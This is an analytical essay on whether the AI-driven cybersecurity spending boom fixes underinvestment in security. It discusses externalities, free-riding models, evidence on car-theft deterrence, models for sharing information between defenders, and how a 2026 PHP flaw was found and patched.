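Attackers face some natural limits, though. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes an attacker who uses AI to write scam emails to a company's employees. The emails cost almost nothing, but the attacker gradually runs out of employees who are easy to identify and whose social media pages contain something useful. Cheaper attacks therefore needn't cause proportionally more damage, and defenders may not need to increase their spending as fast as attackers increase their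 output.

Some people reach a similar conclusion by putting the burden of proof on those who claim a market failure. Eli Dourado's Mercatus paper *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* concludes that the alleged failures are much smaller than they first appear and that naive regulation could easily do more harm than good. Dourado relies partly on Ronald Coase, an economist who showed that people on both sides of a spillover can sometimes bargain to a solution, and on Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources through their own norms. OSERA, the banks' planned alliance, is a good example of such bargaining, which is much easier for a few banks than for all of a software library's users.

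The weakest step in the demand view is Garg's starting point, the growth in sales. That growth shows that buyers have strong reasons to protect themselves, which is consistent with the underinvestment worry. Sales would also have grown if companies had more computers, data and attackers to deal with than in 2004. The arguments about vendors and platforms are better because they explain how protection could reach people who don't pay for it.

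In *Covenants without the Sword*, Garg (2022) criticizes two decades of research for assuming that all organizations have the same business drivers, similar exposure to attack and equally informed customers. Garg argues that voluntary arrangements may work better than regulation because they can change with experience, while rules lag behind attackers. But Garg accepts that incentives vary by sector, and asks only that any intervention take account of them.

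### The underinvestment view

People who think the boom leaves the worry standing don't need to deny that security companies sell useful things. Their argument is about who the companies sell to and what they leave out:

1. Organizations buy protection against their own losses and mostly ignore other people's.
2. Vendors build what paying customers want, and keep back knowledge that gives them an edge over competitors.
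3. Buyers often can't tell good protection from bad, so some of the extra money buys very little.
4. Experts are scarce, so a growing commercial market can draw them away from shared work.

So sales can keep growing for years while protection that benefits many people stays well below the amount that would be worthwhile. If the claim about experts is right, growth could even worsen the shortage.

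The most explicit version is in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage*, where Khalid, a graduate student in public policy, argues that firms routinely underinvest in security "not because they lack tools" but because so much of the benefit goes to others. If that is the cause, a boom in tools doesn't address it.

Khalid's main case is the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email program that organizations run on their own servers. Attackers used four previously unknown flaws to get into the email systems of over 30,000 US organizations, including hospitals, town governments and small businesses. Khalid puts the customers' losses at an estimated $2.5 billion, while Microsoft mostly suffered some damage to its reputation and the cost of writing patches. This directly challenges the idea that platform owners bear much of the loss. But it doesn't prove that Microsoft spent too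 little. Khalid infers the underinvestment mainly from how bad the outcome was, and a company can spend a sensible amount on security and still have a terrible year.

Khalid's other example, the NotPetya attack of 2017, has the same difficulty. The attackers spread destructive software through an update to a popular accounting program in Ukraine. It halted port operations at the shipping company Maersk and cut off the drugmaker Merck from critical manufacturing systems. A White House assessment put the total damage at over $10 billion, most of which fell on organizations other than the maker of the accounting program. This is very good evidence that spillovers can be huge, but it doesn't show whether a worthwhile amount of extra spending would have prevented the attack.

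Khalid's argument about quality is harder to reconcile with the demand view. It draws on George Akerlof's paper on used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling and the market fills up with bad ones. Security buyers have a similar problem, because a year without a breach could mean that a product stopped attacks or that it never faced any. Healey and colleagues add that even an experienced chief information security officer has no easy way to find out whether a piece of technology is secure. BCG, which is enthusiastic about the market, also says that many vendors overpromise on products that make little use of AI and don't improve outcomes. If this is common, some of the extra spending isn't improving security.

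Small organizations also often pay an outside company to run their computers, and that company's interests differ from theirs. In the Exchange attack, according to Khalid, some of these companies put off installing Microsoft's patches, partly because they had to test them first or had too many clients to serve at once. The clients bore the risk in the meantime, and many didn't know how urgent the problem was.

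Khalid also doubts that threats raise spending in time. Executives tend to assume that attackers will hit somebody else, and many chief executives delayed major AI security investments until after an attack on their own firm, which is why Khalid calls security a "regret-driven" field. This is compatible with the demand view, since regret does eventually produce spending. But that spending comes after the attack has damaged the company, and the attack may also have harmed outsiders.

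The AI security market may be growing quickly, but the threat may be growing faster. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that works on national security, notes that sophisticated cyberattacks have required months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, and argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove this bottleneck. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar argument about trailing-edge organizations, and predicts that attacks will increase dramatically while AI defenses provide only limited relief.

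Dykstra and Yurcik make the most ambitious argument for the underinvestment view. They call government coordination of cybersecurity "economically necessary rather than merely beneficial" and use public health as their model. US life expectancy has risen by over 30 years since 1900, and they attribute about 25 of those years to public health advances such as vaccination and sanitation. Those advances depended on shared data about who was getting sick, trials of what worked, and agencies that could coordinate a response. No hospital could have supplied these by treating its own patients better. Dykstra and Yurcik therefore want a national Cyber Public Health System that would set data standards, fund research and coordinate responses to attacks.

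Part of their reasoning is that attackers try their methods on many targets and learn what works, while each defender sees only the attacks on itself. This underrates the large security vendors, which also see attacks on thousands of organizations, though they may not share what they learn. According to Khalid, effective AI detection needs vast amounts of fresh attack data, which dominant companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon often treat as confidential.

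Customers who buy security because they are frightened might also spend less once the protection starts to work. Governments did this in public health, putting less into controlling infectious diseases as those diseases declined during the twentieth century. Dykstra and Yurcik blame this complacency for part of the damage from AIDS and drug-resistant tuberculosis.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because criminals, unlike viruses, can look for companies with poor security. Better security at one company may therefore divert attacks to others, which makes the size and even the direction of the spillover less certain than in medicine. A case for public money that relies on the vaccination example has to deal with this.

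Open-source maintainers have a more concrete complaint. Sharma (2023), in the *North Carolina Law Review*, says that they are struggling to support over three-quarters of the world's code, while the companies that benefit most fail to take basic precautions when using it. When attackers exploit the code, those companies leave an overworked community to fix it. Sharma thinks that the few companies and governments already helping can't do enough on their own, and that the law should compel the other beneficiaries to help. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* likewise describes advanced security tools as a luxury for organizations with large budgets. It proposes giving maintainers the tools for free, on the grounds that any cost would hold back adoption.

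That offer brings in the AI companies, which could in principle supply what buyers don't. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say AI companies have some reason to invest in defense, because it improves their public image and because they rely on the same software supply chains as everyone else. They say these incentives work "only to a certain extent," since the companies want to limit their own liability and bad publicity, which is a different goal from protecting the nation. The two goals overlap a good deal, though, because a company that fears blame for a catastrophe has a reason to help prevent one, as long as people would trace the catastrophe back to its model.

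The claim that growth draws experts away from shared work is the least developed part of the underinvestment view. It is consistent with the shortage of security staff. It is also consistent with a remark in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that nearly all of the relatively few technical experts work in the private sector. But CSIS makes that remark while discussing how hard it is to write good policy, and it doesn't say that the boom caused the problem. Commercial growth can also help shared projects, since many people write Linux as part of a paid job. Showing that growth draws experts away would require evidence that maintainers or public-sector defenders are leaving for security companies faster than before.

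### The complement view

Other writers accept most of the praise for the market and much of the criticism. In their view, companies are good at inventing and selling AI defenses, and someone else has to make sure that those defenses end up in the right places. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The market is already producing capable tools, and large companies have their own reasons to use them.
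2. A tool protects an organization only if the organization can run it, which takes money, staff and systems that can tolerate changes.
3. Nobody earns much by coordinating everyone's defenses or by serving organizations that can't pay.
4. Governments can pay for this work and bring the parties together, at a cost well below the harm it would prevent.

Public action should therefore add to the market and help spread its products, without trying to replace it.

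Kertai and Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technology and light regulation, hold a nearly pure version of this view. "Industry is already responding," they write, citing Project Glasswing as their example. They want the federal government to extend that kind of AI defense to energy, water, transportation and healthcare. Agencies and AI companies would test models together against realistic attacks and share information about new methods of attack. Congress would also create a one-time, $500 million matching credit program to fund the use of advanced AI models for finding and reducing flaws in critical or widely used systems.

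They justify the spending on the grounds that cyberattacks cost the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. At a low estimate of $20 billion, the program would pay for itself if it reduced a single year's losses by 2.5%. That is a small reduction, but the comparison doesn't show that the program would achieve it. A matching program also favors organizations that have funds to contribute. A water utility with one part-time technician might get nothing, depending on how Congress wrote the rules.

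CSIS asks for more lasting changes. It argues that AI "will not automatically bolster defenders" and will help them only if governments, companies and nonprofits deliberately get the tools into wide use. CSIS expects large technology companies to improve their own and their users' defenses out of self-interest. It doesn't expect the same for open-source projects, small businesses or local utilities with old control systems, so it wants Congress to fund them and a coalition of companies to help secure them. It also proposes that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws matter most, and that a new federally funded research center collect data on breaches. CSIS acknowledges that the best results from AI defense so far come from pilots and controlled settings. This slightly weakens its case for spreading the tools, since some of them may work poorly in a real water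 plant.

In their National Academies report, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna say that AI can help raise the level of security across society, but that this will require "new incentives and coordination mechanisms." They see a precedent in the early internet, when companies connected computers much faster than they learned to secure them. Major break-ins eventually led to better software practices, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. This history gives some support to all three views. Companies did respond to losses, as the demand view predicts, but it took years, and regulation was part of the response. The Academies say the report offers no formal recommendations, so it is not an endorsement of any particular program.

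In the longer run, the National Academies think defenders could gain a structural advantage, because AI that continuously monitors a network works better the more it can see, and defenders can see more of their own systems than attackers can. Much of the complement view's optimism rests on arguments like this one. If AI eventually favors defense, public money is mostly needed to get people through a dangerous few years, but otherwise the spending will have to continue.

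Economists have suggested ways to do this that rely less on direct spending. Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, describe a "disconnect" between how seriously people say they take the risk of a catastrophic failure and what firms and policymakers do about it. They want governments to shape the market through incentives, carefully designed regulation and digital public goods, and they expect this to help new security firms enter. Auburn University's *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* suggests that government agencies could use their power as customers by writing contracts that fine a software vendor for failing to fix serious flaws within a set time. Because the vendor ships the same software to everyone, its other customers would benefit too. This approach can't work for a software library that has no vendor to sign the contract.

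Even the most expensive proposal here is small compared with the market. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage suggests that the US government bring together AI companies, defenders, industry and donors to secure open-source code and critical infrastructure, with $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years. That is $800 million a year, or about 0.3% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on security in 2026. If the complement view is right, a small amount of well-targeted funding would help the public more than the same amount of extra sales.

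Coordination doesn't always have to come from the government. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* looks at industries that have policed themselves, such as American stockbrokers, and finds that self-policing is more credible when it has independent experts, real consequences for staying out, enough participants to prevent free riding, and an outside backstop such as a regulator, insurer or court. By that standard, voluntary programs like Glasswing need some outside support to be dependable. The US government has begun to offer some. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) reports that on July 14, 2026, the government announced Gold Eagle, an initiative in which government and industry coordinate on finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

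The complement view assumes that governments will do this work reasonably well. Garg and Dourado doubt that they will, and even Ji and Lohn, who want a larger public role, say that the federal government has so far only reacted to AI threats instead of planning ahead. Public help can also weaken private effort. Healey and colleagues note that firms may protect themselves too little because they trust their government or the big technology companies to defend cyberspace. And if a subsidy pays for a review that a group of banks was about to fund, the public gains nothing for the money it spends.

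Healey and colleagues would settle these questions sector by sector. They want regulators to name the specific failure a rule is meant to correct and show that the failure exists, and they ask the same care of anyone who wants to remove a rule. They think regulation may already have gone too far in some sectors.

The complement view and the underinvestment view often lead to similar policies, and Ji and Lohn could fit under either. The two views differ on whether more commercial growth helps. On the complement view, a bigger market gives a public program better and cheaper tools to hand out, so the boom helps but isn't enough on its own. On the underinvestment view, the same growth may leave the shared work undone or compete with it for people. The demand view differs from both on how much is left for a public program to do.

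### Five questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could change a reasonable person's mind on each of these questions:

1. Does one organization's protection mostly help other organizations, or does it mostly send attackers to them?
2. Is anyone repairing the software that everyone shares, and do users then install the repairs?
3. Do organizations that can't pay much, such as small water utilities, get good protection anyway through cheaper products and safer platforms?
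4. Where buyers leave a gap, do AI companies, donors and governments give enough, and for long enough, to fill it?
5. Does anyone pay for protection against catastrophic risks?

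## Whether one organization's protection helps or harms the others

When a bank improves its security, other organizations may become safer because attackers can no longer use the bank's computers to reach them. They may also become less safe because attackers look for an easier victim. The worry about underinvestment depends on the help outweighing the harm. If the harm were larger, companies might already be spending too much on their own protection, and a boom in sales would make that worse.

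### How spending and the shortfall can grow together

Economists usually start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In it, a single firm faces some chance of a breach, and each dollar it spends on security lowers that chance by less than the dollar before. The firm keeps spending until one more dollar would cut its expected loss (the chance of a breach times the damage) by just one dollar. For the kinds of breach probability that Gordon and Loeb considered, the firm's total spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no protection.

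Suppose a firm that spends z dollars on security has this chance of a breach:

p = 0.5 / (1 + 0.00005z)

With no spending, the chance of a breach is 50%. The first $20,000 halves it, and the next $40,000 halves it again. If a breach would cost the firm $1 million, the firm does best to spend $80,000, which lowers the chance to 10%.

In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended the model to include losses to others. Suppose the same breach would also cost the firm's customers and suppliers $3 million. The worthwhile amount of security spending is now $180,000, which would lower the chance of a breach to 5%. The additional $100,000 would prevent $200,000 of expected losses, but only $50,000 of that is the firm's own, so the firm stops at $80,000. That choice is rational for the firm, which is why the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the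 U.S. Economy* (2018) warns of "rational underinvestment" by private firms.

The same arithmetic shows what we can and can't infer from a boom in spending. The table gives the starting point and two reasons the firm might spend more.

| | Firm's own loss | Loss to others | Firm spends | Worthwhile | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 million | $3 million | $80,000 | $180,000 | $100,000 |
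| All losses grow 2.25 times | $2.25 million | $6.75 million | $130,000 | $280,000 | $150,000 |
| Firm bears more of the same total loss | $2.25 million | $1.75 million | $130,000 | $180,000 | $50,000 |

The firm's spending rises by 62.5% whether attacks become more damaging for everyone or total damage stays the same but customers' contracts make the firm pay for more of it. A market forecast would show the same growth in both cases, even though the shortfall rises by 50% in the first and falls by 50% in the second.

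The reason for the growth in security spending matters more than its size. Some of Garg's incentives, such as security terms in contracts, move losses onto the firm, while more data, more computers and better-equipped attackers raise everyone's losses. Both probably contribute to the growth, and sales figures don't separate their effects.

The answer also depends a little on how one measures the gap. When all losses grow, the firm goes from spending 44% of the worthwhile amount to spending 46%, so the gap narrows slightly as a percentage. But the extra harm that spending the full worthwhile amount would have prevented still grows.

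Better tools can keep the shortfall from growing. If AI made each dollar of protection 2.25 times as effective while all losses grew 2.25 times, the firm would spend about $91,000 and the shortfall would stay at $100,000. These numbers are invented, and a different formula for the chance of a breach would give different ones. They show that spending and the shortfall can rise together, but not that this has happened.

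Gordon and Loeb treat the danger a firm faces as given, but a firm that adopts AI changes that danger. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a firm chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and more to damage once they are inside. Solving Choi's formula for the best level of security shows that a firm that doubles its deployment also doubles its security spending, yet its chance of a breach stays the same and a breach does twice the damage. If part of that damage falls on customers, they are worse off despite the extra spending.

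Choi limits the model to firms that give AI systems broad access before they have the controls to contain them. There may be many such firms, since Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. Restricting what an agent can reach reduces the damage from a breach, including damage to outsiders, and may do more good than buying extra monitoring.

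### Three ways that separate efforts combine

A model of one firm leaves out what other firms do. When many organizations depend on the same protection, the amount of free riding depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with city walls. Each has a close equivalent in computer security.

**Total effort** means that protection depends on everyone's combined effort. Companies that use the same software library might each pay for some hours of code review, and an hour counts the same whichever company pays for it. Each company weighs the cost of another hour against only its own benefit, so the company with the most to gain relative to its costs ends up paying for all the review, and the rest free-ride.

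Adding more users doesn't increase total spending on protection. Suppose the firm above, which would spend $80,000 to avoid a $1 million loss, is one of four identical firms that would each lose $1 million from a flaw in the library. Together they would still spend only $80,000, although $180,000 would be worthwhile. With 100 firms, they would still spend $80,000, although $980,000 would be worthwhile. So free riding should be worst for the most widely used software, unless the users can negotiate, as the banks in OSERA are trying to do.

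The wrong company may also be paying for security. Varian points out that the company with the most at stake does the work even if another could do it more cheaply.

In a **weakest-link** case, everyone's protection depends on whoever does least. If a group of companies have systems that trust one another, an intruder who gets into one can reach them all. No company gains by being more careful than the least careful member, and none can free-ride, since a company that cuts back lowers its own security along with everyone else's. Varian finds that if the companies are identical, they can settle on the right amount of protection, so they need not underinvest.

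Companies usually aren't identical, though, and security then falls to the level chosen by the one with the least to gain or the highest costs. A larger group is more likely to include such a company, for example a small supplier with weak defenses. More spending by the best-protected members doesn't raise the group's security. Even identical companies can get stuck at a low level, because it makes no sense for one to be careful if the others aren't. This is the assurance problem that Rosenzweig described, and a minimum standard can help simply because every member then knows what to expect from the others.

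The remedy also differs. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, it is enough to fine the company that could have prevented the failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to the others' losses. In the weakest-link case, courts need to set a standard of care and make companies that fall below it pay.

**Best shot** means that only the best effort counts. Finding a flaw in a shared program comes close to this, because once one team has published a fix, a second team searching for the same flaw is wasting its time. Everyone would like somebody else to do the search, so Varian finds the same underinvestment as with total effort. But it may be easier to correct, because a funder has to pay only one capable team. AI models that find flaws are well suited to this case, since one expensive search can benefit every user of the program.

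Real cases often mix the three. One team's search can produce a patch for everyone, but a group of connected companies stays vulnerable until every member has installed it.

### When attackers choose somebody else

Protecting one organization can help the others or make no difference to them, but it can also harm them by diverting attacks their way. For example, a ransomware gang might have enough staff for ten attacks a month and a hundred companies that it could break into. If one company improves its security, the gang still carries out ten attacks, and each of the other 99 companies is slightly more likely to be a victim. If the gang had enough staff to attack all hundred companies, the same improvement would prevent one attack and divert none.

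*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) presents a model in which one organization's protection can help or harm the others. An infection starts at one member of a network and spreads through its connections until it reaches immune members. The more a member spends, the more likely it is to be immune. If attacks hit members at random and every member occupies the same position in the network, they all spend too little, because each ignores that its immunity would stop the infection from reaching others.

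Members can protect themselves too much, rather than too little, when the attacker sees how well each is protected before choosing a target. Each member gains from being a less attractive target than its neighbors, and they respond by protecting themselves more. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which two connected members each choose a 66% chance of immunity, when 63% would be best for the pair. Applying their formulas to the same two members with random attacks gives about 59%, so in this example targeting turns slightly too little protection into slightly too much.

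In the model, whether members invest too little or too much depends on how hard it is for the attacker to aim precisely. If aiming is hard, attacks scatter almost at random and members underinvest, but if it is easy enough, they overinvest. AI therefore has two opposite effects. It can study thousands of companies and pick out the weakest, which makes diversion more likely. It can also let a gang attack a hundred companies at once instead of ten, which leaves fewer attacks to divert. It's not clear which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a gang that sends out millions of scam emails and one that spends weeks on each victim.

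An attacker who gives up on one firm may move to a similar one. If a breach there would do the same total damage, the first firm spends too much only when the share of its prevented attacks that are diverted this way is larger than the share of the damage that falls on outsiders. In the worked example, outsiders bear $3 million of the $4 million in damage, so the firm's $80,000 would be too much only if more than three-quarters of its prevented attacks moved elsewhere. For a firm whose breaches harm nobody else, any diversion means overspending.

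Attackers can also give up entirely. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the attacker quits if the defender has lower costs relative to what it stands to gain, and the defender then spends just enough to keep the attacker out. If the attacker has the lower relative costs, the defender has to spend as much as it can. The best field evidence on whether real criminals quit or move to other targets comes from car theft.

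### What car thieves did

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief steals the car, the company switches the transmitter on remotely and the police can follow the signal. In the United States, cars with LoJack carried no visible sign of it, so thieves could not tell which cars had one.

Thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, so an owner who installed it was just as likely to have the car stolen, though more likely to get it back. But it made stealing any car riskier. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that LoJack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that in high-crime areas one more LoJack was worth up to 15 times what it cost society. Buyers got less than a tenth of the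 benefit, so too few people bought it, and insurance discounts were far too small to make up the difference.

NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that theft rates fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after LoJack arrived. Those are total declines, and factors other than LoJack may have contributed.

In Mexico, thieves could learn which cars had the same device. From 2001, Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts and found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without the program, so roughly 18% of the reduction came from thefts moving elsewhere.

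Thieves did not clearly switch to other models, either in the same states or elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro takes this as a sign that many of them wanted parts for particular cars, so a different model was a poor substitute.

The same device thus helped unprotected owners when it was hidden from thieves and harmed some of them when it was visible. The Mexican results are also evidence that visible protection does more than move crime around, since about four-fifths of the decrease was a net reduction. If 18% of prevented cyberattacks moved to similar firms, the amount worth spending in the worked example would fall from $180,000 to about $161,000, which is still twice what the firm spends.

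The share of crime diverted to other targets may be much higher for computers. A car thief in Mexico City has to travel to reach a state without LoJack, while a hacker can try another company in seconds. Many cybercriminals will also take money from any company, whereas some car thieves need parts for a particular model, such as a Ford Windstar. But automated attacks that hit every reachable computer leave little room for diversion. Measurements of diversion between cyber targets are hard to find, so conclusions about whether one organization's protection helps or harms others rest mostly on theory and on comparisons like this one.

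### Pooling what defenders notice

LoJack, a hidden car tracker, worked because thieves faced the same risk whichever car they stole. Online defenses could have a similar effect if what one defender noticed about an attacker helped all the others catch that attacker. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for this kind of sharing.

In the model, one attacker and one defender both invest in AI. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and the defender's AI less effective, for instance by finding ways past a detector or flooding the security team with false alarms. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount. The more AI the defender has installed, the more the attacker gains by weakening it, so defensive spending gives attackers another reason to invest.

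The defender has to protect several attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. A suspicious login to a cloud account may help the defender to recognize a dangerous email, if its systems connect the two. Before either side has invested in AI, the balance between them is

R = αN^ρ / [δs(1 + γ(N − 1))]

R compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Above 1, the attacker's investment has the larger effect, and below 1 the defender's does. The symbols are:

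- α (alpha): how much the attacker's first unit of AI strengthens attacks
- N: the number of attack surfaces
- ρ (rho): how thinly the defender's capacity to deal with warning signs spreads as surfaces are added, from 0 if capacity keeps pace with them to 1 if a fixed capacity has to cover them all
- δ (delta): how effective the defender's AI is before attackers adapt to it
- s: how many useful signals of attack the defender can gather and act on
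- γ (gamma): how much a signal from one surface helps on the others, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully

With α = 1, δs = 5, ρ = 1 and a single surface, R is 0.2, which strongly favors the defender. The table shows what happens with more surfaces.

| Sharing between surfaces (γ) | R with 10 surfaces | R with 100 surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Without sharing, the attacker's investment has twice the effect of the defender's once there are ten surfaces. Even a little sharing (γ = 0.1) makes the two sides nearly even, and at that level R never exceeds 2, however many surfaces the defender adds. Full sharing brings R back to 0.2, the same as if there were only one surface.

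The result depends heavily on ρ, which Bono expects to be close to 1 when human analysts' attention is the limit and closer to 0 when automated systems do the work. At ρ = 0, R with ten surfaces is 0.2 even with no sharing. So an AI monitoring service that reads alerts as fast as they arrive might solve much of the problem that makes sharing valuable, though sharing would still help.

R also doesn't measure what either side pays or how likely a breach is. It describes the start of the race, and it rises as the defender installs more AI, because the attacker then has more to wear down. A defender that begins with an advantage can therefore lose some of it.

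Sharing signals can also change how attackers work. An elaborate attack that touches many surfaces leaves traces on all of them, so a defender that connects its signals well can make such attacks unprofitable and push attackers toward simpler, less powerful methods. Bono expects a government-backed group with a valuable target to simplify its tactics rather than go away. Sharing also can't stop an attack that arrives inside a trusted supplier's software, as in the SolarWinds case; it can only help catch what the attackers do next.

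The argument so far concerns one organization connecting its own signals, which it has an incentive to do. Bono then extends it to many organizations and concludes that they buy too much private defense, because each one's protection sends attackers to the others, and too little shared detection, because it is a public good.

This conclusion would mean that most of the money in the spending boom was going to the wrong kind of protection. But Bono argues for it by analogy and does not derive it for many defenders. The formula includes no other organizations that a defender could share with or send attackers to. Bono acknowledges this and calls the combined claim a conjecture.

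The argument about shared detection is more convincing than the one about private defense because it relies on standard public-goods reasoning. The argument about private defense depends on protection very strongly diverting attacks to other targets. Bono calls private defense a zero-sum contest, in which one defender's gain is another's loss. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, organizations can invest either too much or too little, and in Mexico less than a fifth of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. If breaches also do a lot of damage to outsiders, companies may be buying too little of both shared detection and private defense.

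The paper lists no affiliation for Bono, so readers can't tell from it whether Bono has a commercial interest in the answer. It would be useful to know, because the paper ends by stressing the importance of platforms that combine signals on a large scale, which the biggest security vendors sell.

### What is known about sharing information

Dykstra and Yurcik illustrate the value of pooled information with the London cholera outbreak of 1854. The physician John Snow marked each death and the public water pumps on a map, and saw that the deaths clustered around a single pump on Broad Street. No household could have worked this out from its own illness. Officials removed the pump's handle, and the outbreak ended.

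According to Dykstra and Yurcik, defenders of computer systems rarely have such a map because organizations share what they learn only within limited circles. In January 2024, Google and the CyberGreen Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public-health methods in security, brought together 35 researchers to discuss the problem. The researchers agreed that organizations could start collecting the right data immediately.

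These are good reasons to think that sharing would help, but they don't show how much it has helped. To know how many break-ins a shared warning prevented, we would need to know how many there would have been without it. The earlier problem of counting breaches is harder here because the organizations a warning protects may not know they were targets.

Dykstra and Yurcik think controlled trials should be easier to run in security than in medicine, because technicians can wipe an infected computer and start it again. To test sharing, researchers could give early warnings to a random half of a group of similar organizations and count break-ins in both halves. If the organizations without warnings did worse than before the trial, the warnings might be diverting attackers to them, but if they did better, the benefits would be spreading, as they did with hidden LoJack.

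Companies also have reasons besides free riding to keep quiet. A warning may reveal a company's own breach or help a competitor. A large vendor can do much of the pooling that Bono wants, but only for its own customers.

### Which AI tools help others

We can reasonably judge how a security product affects other organizations by what an attacker loses when it works. An attacker turned away by a login check at the first attempt has lost a few seconds and can try the next company. But if a monitoring service lets the attacker in, records the methods and passes them on, the attacker may have to replace tools that took months to build. The table applies this test to the main kinds of AI security tool. Its entries are inferences from the models and the car studies, because individual products have no comparable field results.

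| Kind of tool | Likely effect on other organizations |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, with the findings shared | Helps, because others can block the same methods |
| Monitoring, with the findings kept private | Helps a little if attackers lose tools or face arrest, but may also divert them |
| Searching shared software for flaws and sending fixes to the maintainers | Helps everyone who installs the fixes |
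| Protection for laptops and servers | Helps when attackers want the machine for attacking others, may divert them when they want its data |
| Limits on what AI agents can do | Helps people whom a faulty or hijacked agent could harm |
| Login checks and checks of cloud settings | Protects the buyer and its partners, but may divert attackers who can choose among similar victims |

Cloud security, the fastest-growing part of the market, is among the protections most likely to divert attackers to other organizations. It may still be worth buying, even for society as a whole, because it also protects the people whose records the buyer holds. And if attackers already scan the whole internet for open databases, they won't find the others any sooner because one was closed.

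Whether buyers advertise a security product can matter as much as what it does. A bank that advertises its new AI monitoring tells criminals which bank to avoid, as Ford's dealers did. If many banks adopted the monitoring and none said so, criminals would have to treat every bank as if it had it, including those that never bought it.

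## Whether software that everyone shares is being repaired

AI models have made it much cheaper to search shared software for flaws, and several companies now search open-source code at their own expense. But attackers can still use a known flaw that nobody has fixed. Whether shared code is getting safer depends on the slower steps after the search, when people check the report, then write, package and install a patch. In 2026, a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, went through all of these steps publicly.

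### How one flaw in PHP got its patch

PHP gives each request from a visitor's browser a limited amount of memory. If a request uses it all, PHP stops the request and cleans up what it left behind. An attacker could make a request run out of memory when PHP had set up only part of some internal data. PHP would then treat the unfinished data as complete, and a skilled attacker could use this error to run programs on the server. On one common type of web server, the attack worked with the default settings and without a password.

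The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the flaw to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, paid for the audit, and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out. A developer on contract to the foundation was fixing one of Quarkslab's findings when the first signs of the memory problem appeared. Someone suggested a theoretical attack, but nobody found a way to carry it out, and the team had other flaws with obvious consequences to deal with.

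The security team tried to fix the flaw, but each repair it came up with would have caused trouble for someone. As Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure*, one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared releasing the wrong repair, so work stopped and restarted for months.

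The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions. Only the lack of resources is underinvestment, since more money would not have changed the rule that nearly everyone had to agree. The team has since started moving to majority decisions.

The search resumed on July 30, 2026, when a security firm called Calif began auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it 13 days later. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task in Varian's terms, so one successful search is enough, but the second and third helped to show how serious the problem was. They also suggest that a capable attacker could have found it at about the same time.

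The foundation then made the repair its security staff's top priority, and the PHP project released it on October 21, ten weeks after the first working attack. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, which the foundation says would have been impossible without its funding. The people who dealt with the emergency included paid staff, some of whom had joined only that summer, whereas Quintin describes PHP as the work of volunteers in their free time.

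The repair took ten weeks after months of stalled work, which is good evidence that paid staff help, though the foundation was also appealing for money when it made that point. But the team now had more people and proof of an attack that would work on a huge number of websites. The proof probably explains why the repair became urgent, and the extra people probably explain why it didn't take much longer.

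Different organizations did and paid for each step:

| Step | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem in 2024 | A PHP developer following up on Quarkslab's audit | The PHP Foundation, and the Sovereign Tech Agency for the audit |
| Finding a working attack | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | OpenAI's program and the companies themselves |
| Checking the reports and writing the patch | PHP's security team and the foundation's staff | The foundation, from sponsorship and grants |
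| Packaging the patch | Linux distributors and other suppliers of PHP | The suppliers |
| Installing the patch | Whoever runs each website | The same people |

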